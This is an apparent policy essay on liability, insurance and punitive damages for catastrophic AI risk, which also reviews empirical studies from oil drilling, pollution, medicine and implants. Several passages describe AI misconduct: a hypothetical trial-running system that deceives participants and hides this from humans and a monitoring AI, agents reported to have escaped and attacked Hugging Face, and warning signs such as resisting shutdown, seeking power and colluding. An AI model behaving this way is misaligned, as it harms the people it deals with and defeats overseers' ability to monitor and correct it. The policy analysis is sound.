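The pool gives a reactor's owner little reason to prevent its own accidents, because the owner pays the same share as everyone else. In the $10 billion example, the owner of the reactor that failed pays $100 million into the pool, though it also loses the plant, which may be worth billions. The pool does give every owner a reason to worry about safety at the others' plants. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect member companies' plants.

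### An AI version and the objection to caps

Supporters of a similar scheme for AI want frontier developers to be strictly liable for catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes. Liability would be exclusive, so victims would claim against the developer and not its suppliers or customers. It would also be capped, and developers would have to insure it. Supporters hope that insurers would restrain the most optimistic developers, but they don't see the scheme as a substitute for regulation.

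Weil objects to the upper limit because a developer has no financial reason to prevent harm above it. In the example, if liability were capped at $16 billion, the developer with $100 billion would expect to pay $130 million with the advanced regime and $216 million with the comprehensive one. It would therefore choose the advanced regime, and a catastrophe would be five times as likely as with no cap. But $16 billion of compulsory insurance would move the developer with $5 billion up from the basic regime to the advanced one, if the insurer could see its safeguards. The case for the scheme is therefore strongest for small developers, and a legislature could require the insurance without capping what richer developers owe.

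A liability cap also does less harm in nuclear power, because regulators can require the precautions that owners would otherwise have too little reason to take, whereas no regulator can yet do that for frontier AI.

An AI pool would have few members. If six developers had to raise $15 billion, each would have to promise $2.5 billion. Some might not have that much after a disaster that frightened investors away from the whole industry. Developers would have good reason to inspect one another, but they are competitors and would not want to share their secrets.

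### Whether insurers make firms safer

The case for compulsory insurance depends on insurers being able to tell careful developers from careless ones. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that they can, because of the record of more than two decades of cyber insurance. Insurers mostly relied on long questionnaires, which missed details such as how a company had set up its encryption. They based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so better security seldom lowered them. Clients wanted quick checks, and an insurer that insisted on thorough ones risked losing business. Insurers did not predict the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response.

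Supporters of compulsory AI insurance reply that nuclear power is the better guide. Insurers of rare and enormous losses have few claims to learn from, so they have to study how an accident could happen. Supporters expect AI insurers to do the same, monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation. Market structure may also matter. Only one pool of insurers covers nuclear liability in the United States, so a power company that dislikes its inspections can't switch to a more lenient insurer.

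Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about cyber insurance. Allen writes that for years cyber insurers' demands determined companies' security practices, because Congress passed only narrow laws. Both accounts may be right. Companies could have adopted every safeguard their insurers demanded without becoming much safer, because the insurers had little evidence about which ones worked.

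The nuclear comparison has weaknesses as well. Nuclear insurers work alongside a powerful regulator, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety is due to the insurers. They also cover a technology that engineers understand well. Because they pay at most $500 million for an accident, they would lose no more in a $200 billion disaster than in a $1 billion one.

### AI insurance in 2026

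Most business insurance policies once did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers are now ending this "silent AI" cover. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard wording for US liability policies introduced an optional clause that excludes injury and damage arising out of generative AI. Allen reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests to remove AI cover from existing kinds of policy.

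Some of the proposed exclusions are very broad. One from the insurer W.R. Berkley would apply to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff claimed that AI was involved. AIG, one of the largest US insurers, also filed exclusions but said it had "no plans to implement" them yet, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers explicitly cover some losses and exclude others, while older policies leave it unclear whether many losses are covered.

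Insurers have good reasons for caution. They normally rely on customers having accidents at different times, but one flaw in a widely used model could hurt thousands of customers at once. They also can't tell what a typical claim will cost. Allen's examples run from the C$812 that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's bad advice to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

A few specialist insurers sell AI cover, but Allen puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. The developer in the three-regime example would need more than 100 times that amount to choose the comprehensive regime, so a law that required such cover today would amount to a ban.

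Allen fears that the exclusions will work like a ban, because many companies won't use AI without insurance. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, gives a milder warning: he expects "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle has an interest in the matter, since brokers earn money by arranging cover. So far, demand for AI has held up. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times that of a year earlier.

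The exclusions could either improve or reduce safety. A wealthy company that loses its cover has more of its own money at stake and may take more care. When a company with few assets loses cover, the main effect is that its victims can collect less.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company has faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, as well as investigations by US states and foreign regulators. On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million of debt. It blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its explanation doesn't suggest that the lawsuits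 were the cause, but the case still illustrates what injured people can expect from an insolvent developer.

Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that the company wanted to sell its assets free and clear of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. In such a sale, the buyer normally gets the business without its old debts, and the creditors share the sale price. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named a buyer that had bid over $32 million for the app. The News International says $24.7 million of that was cash. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims the company held. A judge was due to consider the sale on 3 and 4 December.

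The bids come to a little over $52 million. Suppose ten families had each won $20 million in court. If their $200 million of claims ranked equally with $50 million of other debts, each family would get about $4.2 million before legal fees. In practice, lenders with a claim on particular assets are usually paid first. The app would keep running under its new owner.

Some of the families had also sued Google, which in 2024 reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle several of the cases. Looking beyond the firm that caused the harm is attractive because a defendant as rich as Google can pay in full.

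### Parent companies and directors

Limited liability normally protects a company's shareholders from its debts, even if the only shareholder is another company. Suppose a parent company with $100 billion keeps its most dangerous model in a subsidiary with $500 million. Under strict liability, the subsidiary buys no safeguards, because even the basic regime costs $10 million and would lower its expected loss by only $5 million. If victims could also sue the parent, the parent would choose the comprehensive regime.

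Shavell recommends extending liability to other parties to the extent that they have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A parent usually has control, but a small investor or a company that rents out computing power may have none. Making those parties liable would raise the price of their money or computers without making the developer much safer. A parent might also respond by selling the subsidiary to someone with less to lose. (Studies of how firms reacted to changes in parent-company liability come later, with the other evidence.)

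Ramakrishnan suggests making directors liable if they failed to hire independent safety experts. This would raise almost no money for victims, since a director with $20 million can't pay for a $200 billion catastrophe, but it could change how companies make decisions. A 1% chance of losing $20 million is an expected loss of $200,000 for the director, while the company pays for safeguards, so even a small personal risk could persuade a director to approve expensive ones. Companies usually insure their directors against lawsuits, though, so the threat would do little unless the law limited that insurance.

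### The state as last insurer

A risk too large for any firm or insurer to pay for is uninsurable, and the public bears it whether or not the government has promised to pay. When the developer with $5 billion chooses the basic regime, there is a 1% chance of $195 billion in harm that it can't pay for, which leaves others with an expected harm of $1.95 billion. If the government promises to cover that harm without charging for it, the promise is a subsidy.

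The government could charge for it instead. The fee would be $1.95 billion under the basic regime and $195 million under the comprehensive one. The developer would then face the full cost to society and choose the comprehensive regime. As with a tax on AI risk, though, officials would have to know how much each regime lowers the risk and check that the developer was following the regime it chose.

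Allen proposes federal support modelled on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under that law, the government pays 80% of an insurer's terrorism losses above a deductible, up to an annual limit of $100 billion for all losses. It charges no premium, but can recover some of the money later through surcharges on policies. The law was meant to keep insurance available. A similar law for AI would probably do the same, but would not make developers act more safely unless the government attached conditions, such as minimum safeguards.

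Required safeguards work even when a firm has little money, but as Shavell points out, they don't make the firm pay for the harm that remains. Suppose the law required the comprehensive regime and releasing the system was worth $250 million to the developer. The developer would expect to pay $205 million, so it would release the system even though the total cost to society would be $400 million. Charging it for the remaining risk as well would stop the release. No payment afterwards can help if the catastrophe kills everyone, which is one reason Weil would use punitive damages to charge developers earlier, for smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

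## Charging firms for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts charge developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, because nobody can collect damages after a large enough one. If an AI system caused a smaller harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay compensatory damages for the harm and punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe.

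In Weil's main example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them. It hides this from the humans in charge and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant gets another $20 million in punitive damages.

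That is a windfall for someone who lost $100,000, and Weil suggests paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

### When the smaller harm might not have happened

Punitive damages of $2 billion cover the whole risk only if the smaller harm was certain to happen. Suppose that nine times out of ten the system would have found enough honest volunteers and nobody would have sued, although the risk of catastrophe was the same. The developer then expects to pay only $200 million for creating an expected loss of $2 billion. As with offences that often go undetected, the court has to divide the expected loss by the chance that the developer will have to pay, which here is one in ten. The punitive damages should be $20 billion, or $200 million for each participant.

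Weil gives a fuller formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages for one victim are

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected loss from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, which is $2 billion here. C_P is the victim's own compensatory damages, and C_T is the total of all harms small enough to pay for. The last two terms, explained below, cancel out if the system causes only one kind of smaller harm.

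Weil defines C_T as the harm the developer should have expected. With a 10% chance of $10 million in harm, C_T is $1 million. Each participant's $100,000 is a tenth of that, so each gets a tenth of N, and the total is the correct $20 billion. But Weil later describes estimating C_T as working out how much harm the system has done. On that reading, C_T is $10 million and the total falls back to $2 billion. Only the first reading gives full deterrence, and under it the jury must estimate how likely the smaller harm was before it happened.

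The E terms are elasticities. E_P measures how far the risk of catastrophe falls when the developer takes precautions against this victim's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the injuries also halve the risk of catastrophe, E_P is 1. If they lower that risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average elasticity for all the smaller harms.

Suppose the trial system also makes arithmetic mistakes in patients' records, which do another $1 million of expected harm and are unrelated to the deception. The elasticity is 1 for the deception and zero for the arithmetic, so the average is 0.5. Patients hurt by bad arithmetic get no punitive damages, while each deceived participant still gets $200 million. The elasticities therefore determine which lawsuits include punitive damages but don't change the expected total of those damages.

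### Preventing the warning and leaving the danger

A developer could respond by preventing the smaller harm without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose it can buy a filter that catches most dishonest recruiting. The filter cuts the chance of the smaller harm from 10% to 1% but doesn't change the risk of catastrophe. The developer can also buy containment software that halves the risk of catastrophe but doesn't affect recruiting. The last three columns of the table give the punitive damages the developer expects to pay.

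| Precaution | Chance of smaller harm | Chance of catastrophe | C_T is harm actually done | C_T is expected harm | C_T is expected harm, developer has $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.2% | $200 million | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Filter | 1% | 0.2% | $20 million | $2 billion | $500 million |
| Containment | 10% | 0.1% | $100 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Both | 1% | 0.1% | $10 million | $1 billion | $500 million |

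If C_T is the expected harm and the developer can pay any award, the formula works as Weil intends. The filter saves the developer nothing, because lawsuits become rarer but awards larger, while containment saves it $1 billion. If C_T is the harm actually done, the filter saves more than containment does.

A developer with $50 billion in assets also prefers the filter, even if the jury uses the correct formula. With the filter, the award for a smaller harm rises to $200 billion, and the developer can pay only a quarter of it. Adding containment would then save the developer nothing, because the award would exceed its assets with or without containment.

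Weil accepts that developers might remove the smaller harms without solving the larger problem. He would therefore attach the punitive damages to injuries that developers would prevent in ways that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This helps when a system does several kinds of harm, as in the arithmetic example, but not in the table, where deceptive recruiting is the only kind and the elasticities cancel out. He also concedes that a developer that eliminated the smaller harms would pay nothing.

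### Catastrophes that come without warning

The proposal works best when smaller harms, or "warning shots", are much more common than catastrophes. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil estimates that with 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten, he thinks punitive damages would probably not deter the most extreme risks.

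In the drug trial, a smaller harm is 50 times as likely as a catastrophe. Weil says in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024) that insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. If that is all a developer can pay, the threat of punitive damages for the smaller harm makes it account for a catastrophe of up to $500 billion (50 times $10 billion), which is half the $1 trillion catastrophe in the example.

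Extinction is much harder to cover. At $10 million a life, 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $80 billion. The award would have to be larger still if a warning was unlikely. (In almost every US state, damages for a death leave out what life was worth to the person who died. A court that followed this rule literally would price a quick and painless extinction at zero. Weil doubts that any court would do so, but wants legislatures to change the rule.)

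Filan suggests that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replies that some dangerous systems would try to take control and fail, and others might have such narrow goals that getting caught afterwards wouldn't stop them. He adds that developers have a reason to be careful if they expect a fair chance of even one near miss before any catastrophe, and that in principle none need ever pay. But he admits that nobody knows how often dangerous systems would cause near misses first. If near misses prove unlikely, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as for new drugs.

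The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind, so warnings do occur. But they are evidence only about systems that people caught, and a system good enough at hiding would leave none.

### Estimating a catastrophe that never happened

If a jury raises its estimate of the risk from 0.2% to 2%, the award grows tenfold, and experts' estimates differ by more than that. Weil answers that regulators need such estimates too, and that juries already rely on competing experts in other technical cases. He adds that juries needn't be accurate as long as they don't err consistently in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

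Awards that are too high and too low cancel out only for developers that can pay the larger ones. Suppose the correct award is $20 billion, but half of juries would award $5 billion and the other half $35 billion. A developer with $50 billion expects to pay the correct amount on average. A developer with $25 billion expects to pay only $15 billion, because it can't pay the larger award in full.

Weil suggests estimating the risk by testing the model for each way it might cause a catastrophe. One set of tests estimates the chance that the model could cause it, and another estimates the chance that it would if it could. If experts put the chance that the trial system could shut down a national power grid at 20%, and the chance that it would then do so at 1%, the combined chance is 0.2%. The sum of the expected losses from all the dangers tested is a minimum for N, because the experts will have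 missed some dangers.

Records of the failure can help with the second set of tests. Logs might show that the trial system misread the rules on consent, which suggests little about larger dangers, or that it planned how to get past the monitor. Weil also lists resistance to being shut down, attempts to gain power, pursuit of long-term goals and collusion with other AI systems as warning signs. The evidence can also help the developer. If the developer could show good reason to be confident that the system aimed only to finish this one trial, the developer might not have risked anything much worse.

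Experts could also rerun the model on similar tasks with more at stake, but very rare behaviour is hard to measure this way. If the model behaves well in 3,000 runs, they can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 runs, and this assumes that it can't detect the test. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion is still an expected loss of $1 billion.

Developers hold much of this evidence. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of punitive damages discourages them from looking for dangers. This concern is greater when a damaging test result could add billions of dollars to an award.

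The jury also has to decide whether to use hindsight. Weil wants N to be the value a reasonable developer would have estimated before release. When choosing which dangers to examine, experts may take the failure into account, but they may not raise their estimates because of it. This rule gives the right result only if the jury also accounts for the chance that the smaller harm would not have happened.

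Suppose one in ten systems of this type is deceptive. Every deceptive system does the smaller harm and has a 2% chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe, while honest systems do neither. Before release, the chance of catastrophe is 0.2%. After the trial, everyone knows that this system is deceptive, so the chance looks like 2%. The jury can reach the correct award of $20 billion by taking 2% of $1 trillion, or by taking 0.2%, which is $2 billion, and dividing it by the 10% chance of the smaller harm. If it uses 2% and also divides by 10%, the award is $200 billion, and if it uses 0.2% without dividing, the award is $2 billion.

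### What American law allows

One obstacle to charging firms for near misses through punitive damages is that these damages usually require malice or recklessness. A developer that released its system after seeing it deceive monitors might count as reckless, because it consciously disregarded a known and substantial risk, but most developers in Weil's near-miss cases would not. Weil argues that the requirement makes little sense if punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that compensatory damages deter too little. But other lawyers think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, and they may see nothing to condemn in a developer that took every known precaution.

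The US Supreme Court has also used the Constitution's guarantee of due process to limit punitive damages. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), the Court held that $2 million in punitive damages was grossly excessive when the buyer had lost $4,000 because the company sold a repainted car as new. It told courts to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to harm, and the penalties for similar misconduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and set the guideline that few awards should exceed a single-digit ratio.

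Weil's $20 million is 200 times each participant's loss, and the corrected $200 million is 2,000 times. If punitive damages were nine times the loss, the developer would pay each participant $900,000 in punitive damages, or $90 million in all, which is less than a twentieth of the $2 billion.

Some decisions support higher multiples. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the company's scheme could have done much more harm. The main opinion borrowed the example of a man who fires into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. He should pay far more than $10, for much the same reason that Weil would charge the developer. However, in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and almost all of the $1 trillion loss would fall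 on people who were never in the drug trial.

Weil doesn't expect courts to make these changes on their own. State legislatures could remove the recklessness requirement, and he thinks a statute might answer part of the constitutional objection by giving developers fair notice. Notice wouldn't solve the problem of harm to strangers. A legislature might avoid that problem by having the state collect the charge as a fine, although the Constitution forbids excessive fines too. Also, when legislatures have changed injury law, they have nearly always done so to limit liability. Weil hopes they will see his proposal as a moderate option if they start to consider banning the most advanced AI.

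He would also require developers to carry insurance. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) says that insurers might then have to cover near misses. Some states, including California and New York, would also have to let companies insure against punitive damages, which they now prohibit.

### Hanson's formula and Trout's fee

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed charging for near misses in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, but wanted a policy that would help if the danger is real and cost little if it isn't. He reasoned that for every such disaster there would probably be many similar failures that stopped short of it. Developers would be strictly liable for those failures and would have to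 show that they could pay. The damages would be

D = (M + H) × F^k

where H is the victims' harm, M and F are numbers fixed in advance, and k counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. In Hanson's list, the AI system:

- was improving itself;
- acted as an agent;
- had a wide range of tasks;
- deceived people intentionally;
- had owners who monitored it negligently;
- had undergone a great change in its values;
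- fought its owners for control of itself;
- stole other people's property.

Hanson did not set values for M and F. If M is $10 million and F is 10, the drug trial's $10 million of harm leads to damages of $2 billion when two conditions apply, agency and deception. If the jury decides that the owners were also negligent in monitoring the system, the damages rise to $20 billion. One disputed yes-or-no answer therefore changes the damages by $18 billion, even though the fixed formula was meant to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary, that it weights every condition equally and that many conditions are matters of degree. He would still welcome a simpler rule than his own if someone could find one that tracked the risk well.

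Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts should charge firms for near misses. He argues that Weil's proposed use of punitive damages is unprecedented and may be unconstitutional, and that smaller harms linked to catastrophic risks might be hard to find. He also expects courts' estimates of these risks to be erratic and to ignore much of what experts know. This would give developers such an unclear signal that they might spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

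Trout prefers a compulsory form of state insurance, with a fee for each training run based on its risk. The government would survey experts, including the developers, about the likelihood of various disasters. It would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly if they expect most others to do so. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. It also rewards honest answers even when they are wrong, so it can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

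The fee has a large practical advantage over Weil's punitive damages, because a developer would pay $2 billion for certain instead of facing a one-in-ten chance of paying $20 billion. A developer with $5 billion could pay the fee but not the award, and the government could collect the fee even if no warning ever came. But the government would have to set the fee before seeing how the system failed. Trout's sample survey question is about the risk from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Unless the survey also covered each developer's safeguards, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one.

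## Checking whether liability changes what firms do

Weil's punitive damages and Trout's fee would make AI safer only if developers behave differently when they expect to pay more. Economists have tested this in older industries, including oil drilling, manufacturing and medicine.

Accidents rise and fall for many reasons, so comparing them before and after a new law isn't enough to show its effect. A good test needs a change in liability that affects some firms but not similar ones. Suppose a state starts making chemical plants pay for leaks, and leaks fall from 10 a year per 100 plants to 6. Over the same years, leaks in a neighbouring state with no such law fall from 9 to 7. Better equipment or a recession may explain a fall of two in both states, so the difference-in-differences estimate attributes only the other two to the law. This estimate is right only if leaks in both states would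 have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether leaks in the two states moved together before the law.

### Texas oil drillers

In 2001 Texas passed a law that made every oil and gas producer buy a bond, a kind of insurance that pays for environmental damage if the firm can't. Each firm had to comply when its yearly licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms that had to buy a bond in April were much like those that had until November. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used these staggered deadlines to measure the law's effects.

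A firm with few assets had been risking mostly other people's money, so the law should have affected small firms most. The table, from Boomhower's online appendix, shows the share of firms that left the industry in the year before the law took effect and in the year it took effect.

| Size of firm | Left in 2001–02 | Left in 2002–03 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
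| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Overall, the law raised the share of firms leaving by about 5 to 7 percentage points. The smallest 80% of firms also cut their output by roughly 5% when they became subject to it. In other years, renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output.

Damage to the environment fell by much more. Departing firms went from abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

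The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the evidence on exits, because Boomhower had to compare the whole state before and after the law. The state made eight other rule changes around that time, but they were mostly procedural. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated fall in blowouts to 51%, which is still large.

Some of the improvement came about because small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market and production shifted to larger firms that obeyed the rules, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Insurers had based premiums partly on a firm's safety record, which cyber insurers seldom managed to do. Small firms complained about the cost. In 2003, those who wanted to relax the law argued that many small producers could not find bonds at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization.

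The bonds also left much of the harm uncovered. A company that buys a separate bond for each well pays $2 per foot of depth, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*, while plugging a well cost about $16 per foot on average in 2024. Firms can also transfer a liability to another firm. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue American wells are especially likely to go to low-revenue firms, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer. This is the same problem as the earlier one of a parent company selling its riskiest subsidiary to someone with less to lose.

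### Factories whose parents stopped paying

A 1998 Supreme Court ruling had the opposite effect to the Texas law, reducing what some companies had to pay. Under Superfund, the US law on toxic sites, a parent company sometimes had to pay for a clean-up that its subsidiary couldn't afford, but federal appeals courts disagreed about when. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to, while in others it was liable only in narrow circumstances, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, so parents in the first group of regions gained protection that parents elsewhere already had.

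Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared factories in the two groups of regions between 1994 and 2003, including factories with the same parent company. After the ruling, toxic releases into the ground, the main focus of Superfund, rose by 5% to 9% at the affected factories relative to the others. The rise was about 17% at factories with publicly traded parents. Factories with no parent company had no increase, so a regional boom is an unlikely explanation.

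The affected factories made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, while their output did not measurably increase. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in poor financial health. The judgment-proof theory predicts this, because a parent gains most from the ruling when its subsidiary is likely to go bankrupt.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Factories report their own emissions, and nearly 85% of the entries for ground pollution are zero. Akey and Appel added one pound to every entry to take logarithms. Percentages calculated this way can depend on the amount added, though they say that adding 1,000 pounds instead made little difference. Other federal rules on waste still applied to these factories, so the result shows the effect of removing one layer of liability. Removing all of it might have had a much larger effect.

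### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

Liability can also make people do too much. American soldiers on active duty can't sue over careless treatment by military doctors at a base hospital, but their families can, and soldiers can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber 2019) uses these differences to estimate how the threat of a lawsuit affects care. It also tracks what happened when base hospitals closed and soldiers had to go to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

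*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (NBER, 2018) summarizes research covering nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. When hospital patients couldn't sue, spending on them was about 5% lower and diagnostic testing was 22% lower. Their outcomes weren't measurably worse, so some of the extra testing of patients who could sue was probably wasted.

Frakes and Gruber call their evidence on spending "suggestive". Soldiers are healthier than most patients, so few die in hospital and a small increase in deaths would be hard to detect. Military doctors are also more likely to be salaried, which may change how they respond to legal risk. The result is more striking because when a soldier's spouse sues over care on a base, the defendant is the government and the doctor doesn't pay. Doctors may still respond to the risk of a lawsuit because they dislike being blamed.

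### Research and new products

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that liability usually encouraged invention among American manufacturers, contrary to what companies often say. At the average level of liability costs, liability was associated with 15% more research spending relative to the size of the firm's business. At very high levels, the relationship turned negative. A likely reason is that firms can profit from inventing safer products when liability is moderate, but find any new product too risky to sell when it is extreme.

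Viscusi and Moore compared different firms in the 1980s, without a change in the law that affected only some of them. Firms that do more research may launch more new products, attract more lawsuits and pay more for insurance, so the research could be causing the liability costs rather than the reverse.

Later studies make better comparisons. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit over one type of device, its chance of applying to sell a new device of that type in a given year fell by about 40%. The fall was about half as large for rivals making the same type. The lawsuits lasted seven years on average, and applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. The companies did not patent less or neglect their other devices.

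One reason for the delay may be that a victim's lawyers can try to use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Lawyers therefore advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, so liability can slow down the repair it is supposed to encourage.

Galasso and Luo checked their result using reports of faulty devices that the public couldn't see. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let makers of about 100 types of device send some reports to a hidden database. Only the public reports made lawsuits more likely. When the researchers used the hidden reports to isolate differences in the risk of being sued, they again found that lawsuits led to fewer new products. The database also supports Ramakrishnan's worry about AI developers, since a company that can hide its failures from the public is less likely to be sued over them.

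Devices that companies introduced during and after a lawsuit seemed safer, because a smaller share of the problems reported with them involved injury or death. But nobody knew how many patients had used each device, so the researchers couldn't calculate how often it hurt someone.

### When lawsuits reach the suppliers

Lawsuits did much wider damage when they hit companies that supplied raw materials. In the 1980s Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint in the United States. The joints began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each joint. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 lawsuits. DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from the material. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost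 it more than $40 million.

DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other large suppliers did the same. In a survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Patents for medical implants then fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. Galasso and Luo left out jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits, so the fall was in patents for other implants, such as heart valves and hip joints. The fall was larger for American inventors than for foreign ones, who could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall.

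In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patenting began to recover four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the loss of new devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not estimate how much patients gained by avoiding devices that would have failed.

DuPont could do almost nothing to make a jaw joint safer except refuse to supply the polymer. Galasso and Luo suggest that the same could happen in AI and robotics, where large companies supply many small ones that would go bankrupt if they hurt someone. The warning applies more to a company that rents out computing power than to a frontier developer, which decides how its model behaves and earns a great deal from the companies that build on it.

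Something similar had already happened with vaccines. In the early 1980s, parents alleged that the whooping-cough part of a common childhood vaccine had caused brain damage. According to the Supreme Court's account in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), people filed nine lawsuits against the manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the middle of the decade. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its yearly sales. When it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of vaccine.

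Congress responded in 1986 with the compensation scheme described earlier. The government finances it by taxing each dose, and injured people don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Amy Finkelstein's 2004 study covered three policies that made developing vaccines more attractive, including this scheme. Galasso and Luo report its main result, a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two policies raised demand for vaccines, so we can't tell from the combined figure how much of the increase was due to protection from lawsuits.

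The whooping-cough vaccine probably also did not cause most of the permanent harm that parents blamed on it. In 2006 Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients with brain disorders that doctors had attributed to the vaccine, and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. A mistaken belief about what causes an injury can drive a useful product off the market before scientists correct the mistake.

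### Inspections, fines and reputation

Most of the evidence on fines comes from studies of pollution, because regulators have inspected the same factories for decades. In a 2005 study of water pollution from American paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the improvement came from mills that had not been fined. Warnings and other enforcement actions without a financial penalty had no detectable effect. But regulators don't choose at random when to fine. If they tend to fine mills after an unusually bad year, violations would probably have fallen the next year anyway.

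Esther Duflo and colleagues avoided this problem by running experiments with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. In one, the regulator chose factories at random for extra inspections. These factories were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution limits, but their average pollution did not fall significantly. The regulator kept its costly punishments for the worst polluters, and the extra inspections did not find more of them. In terms of the earlier formula, the regulator had raised the chance of detection without penalizing most of the violations it detected.

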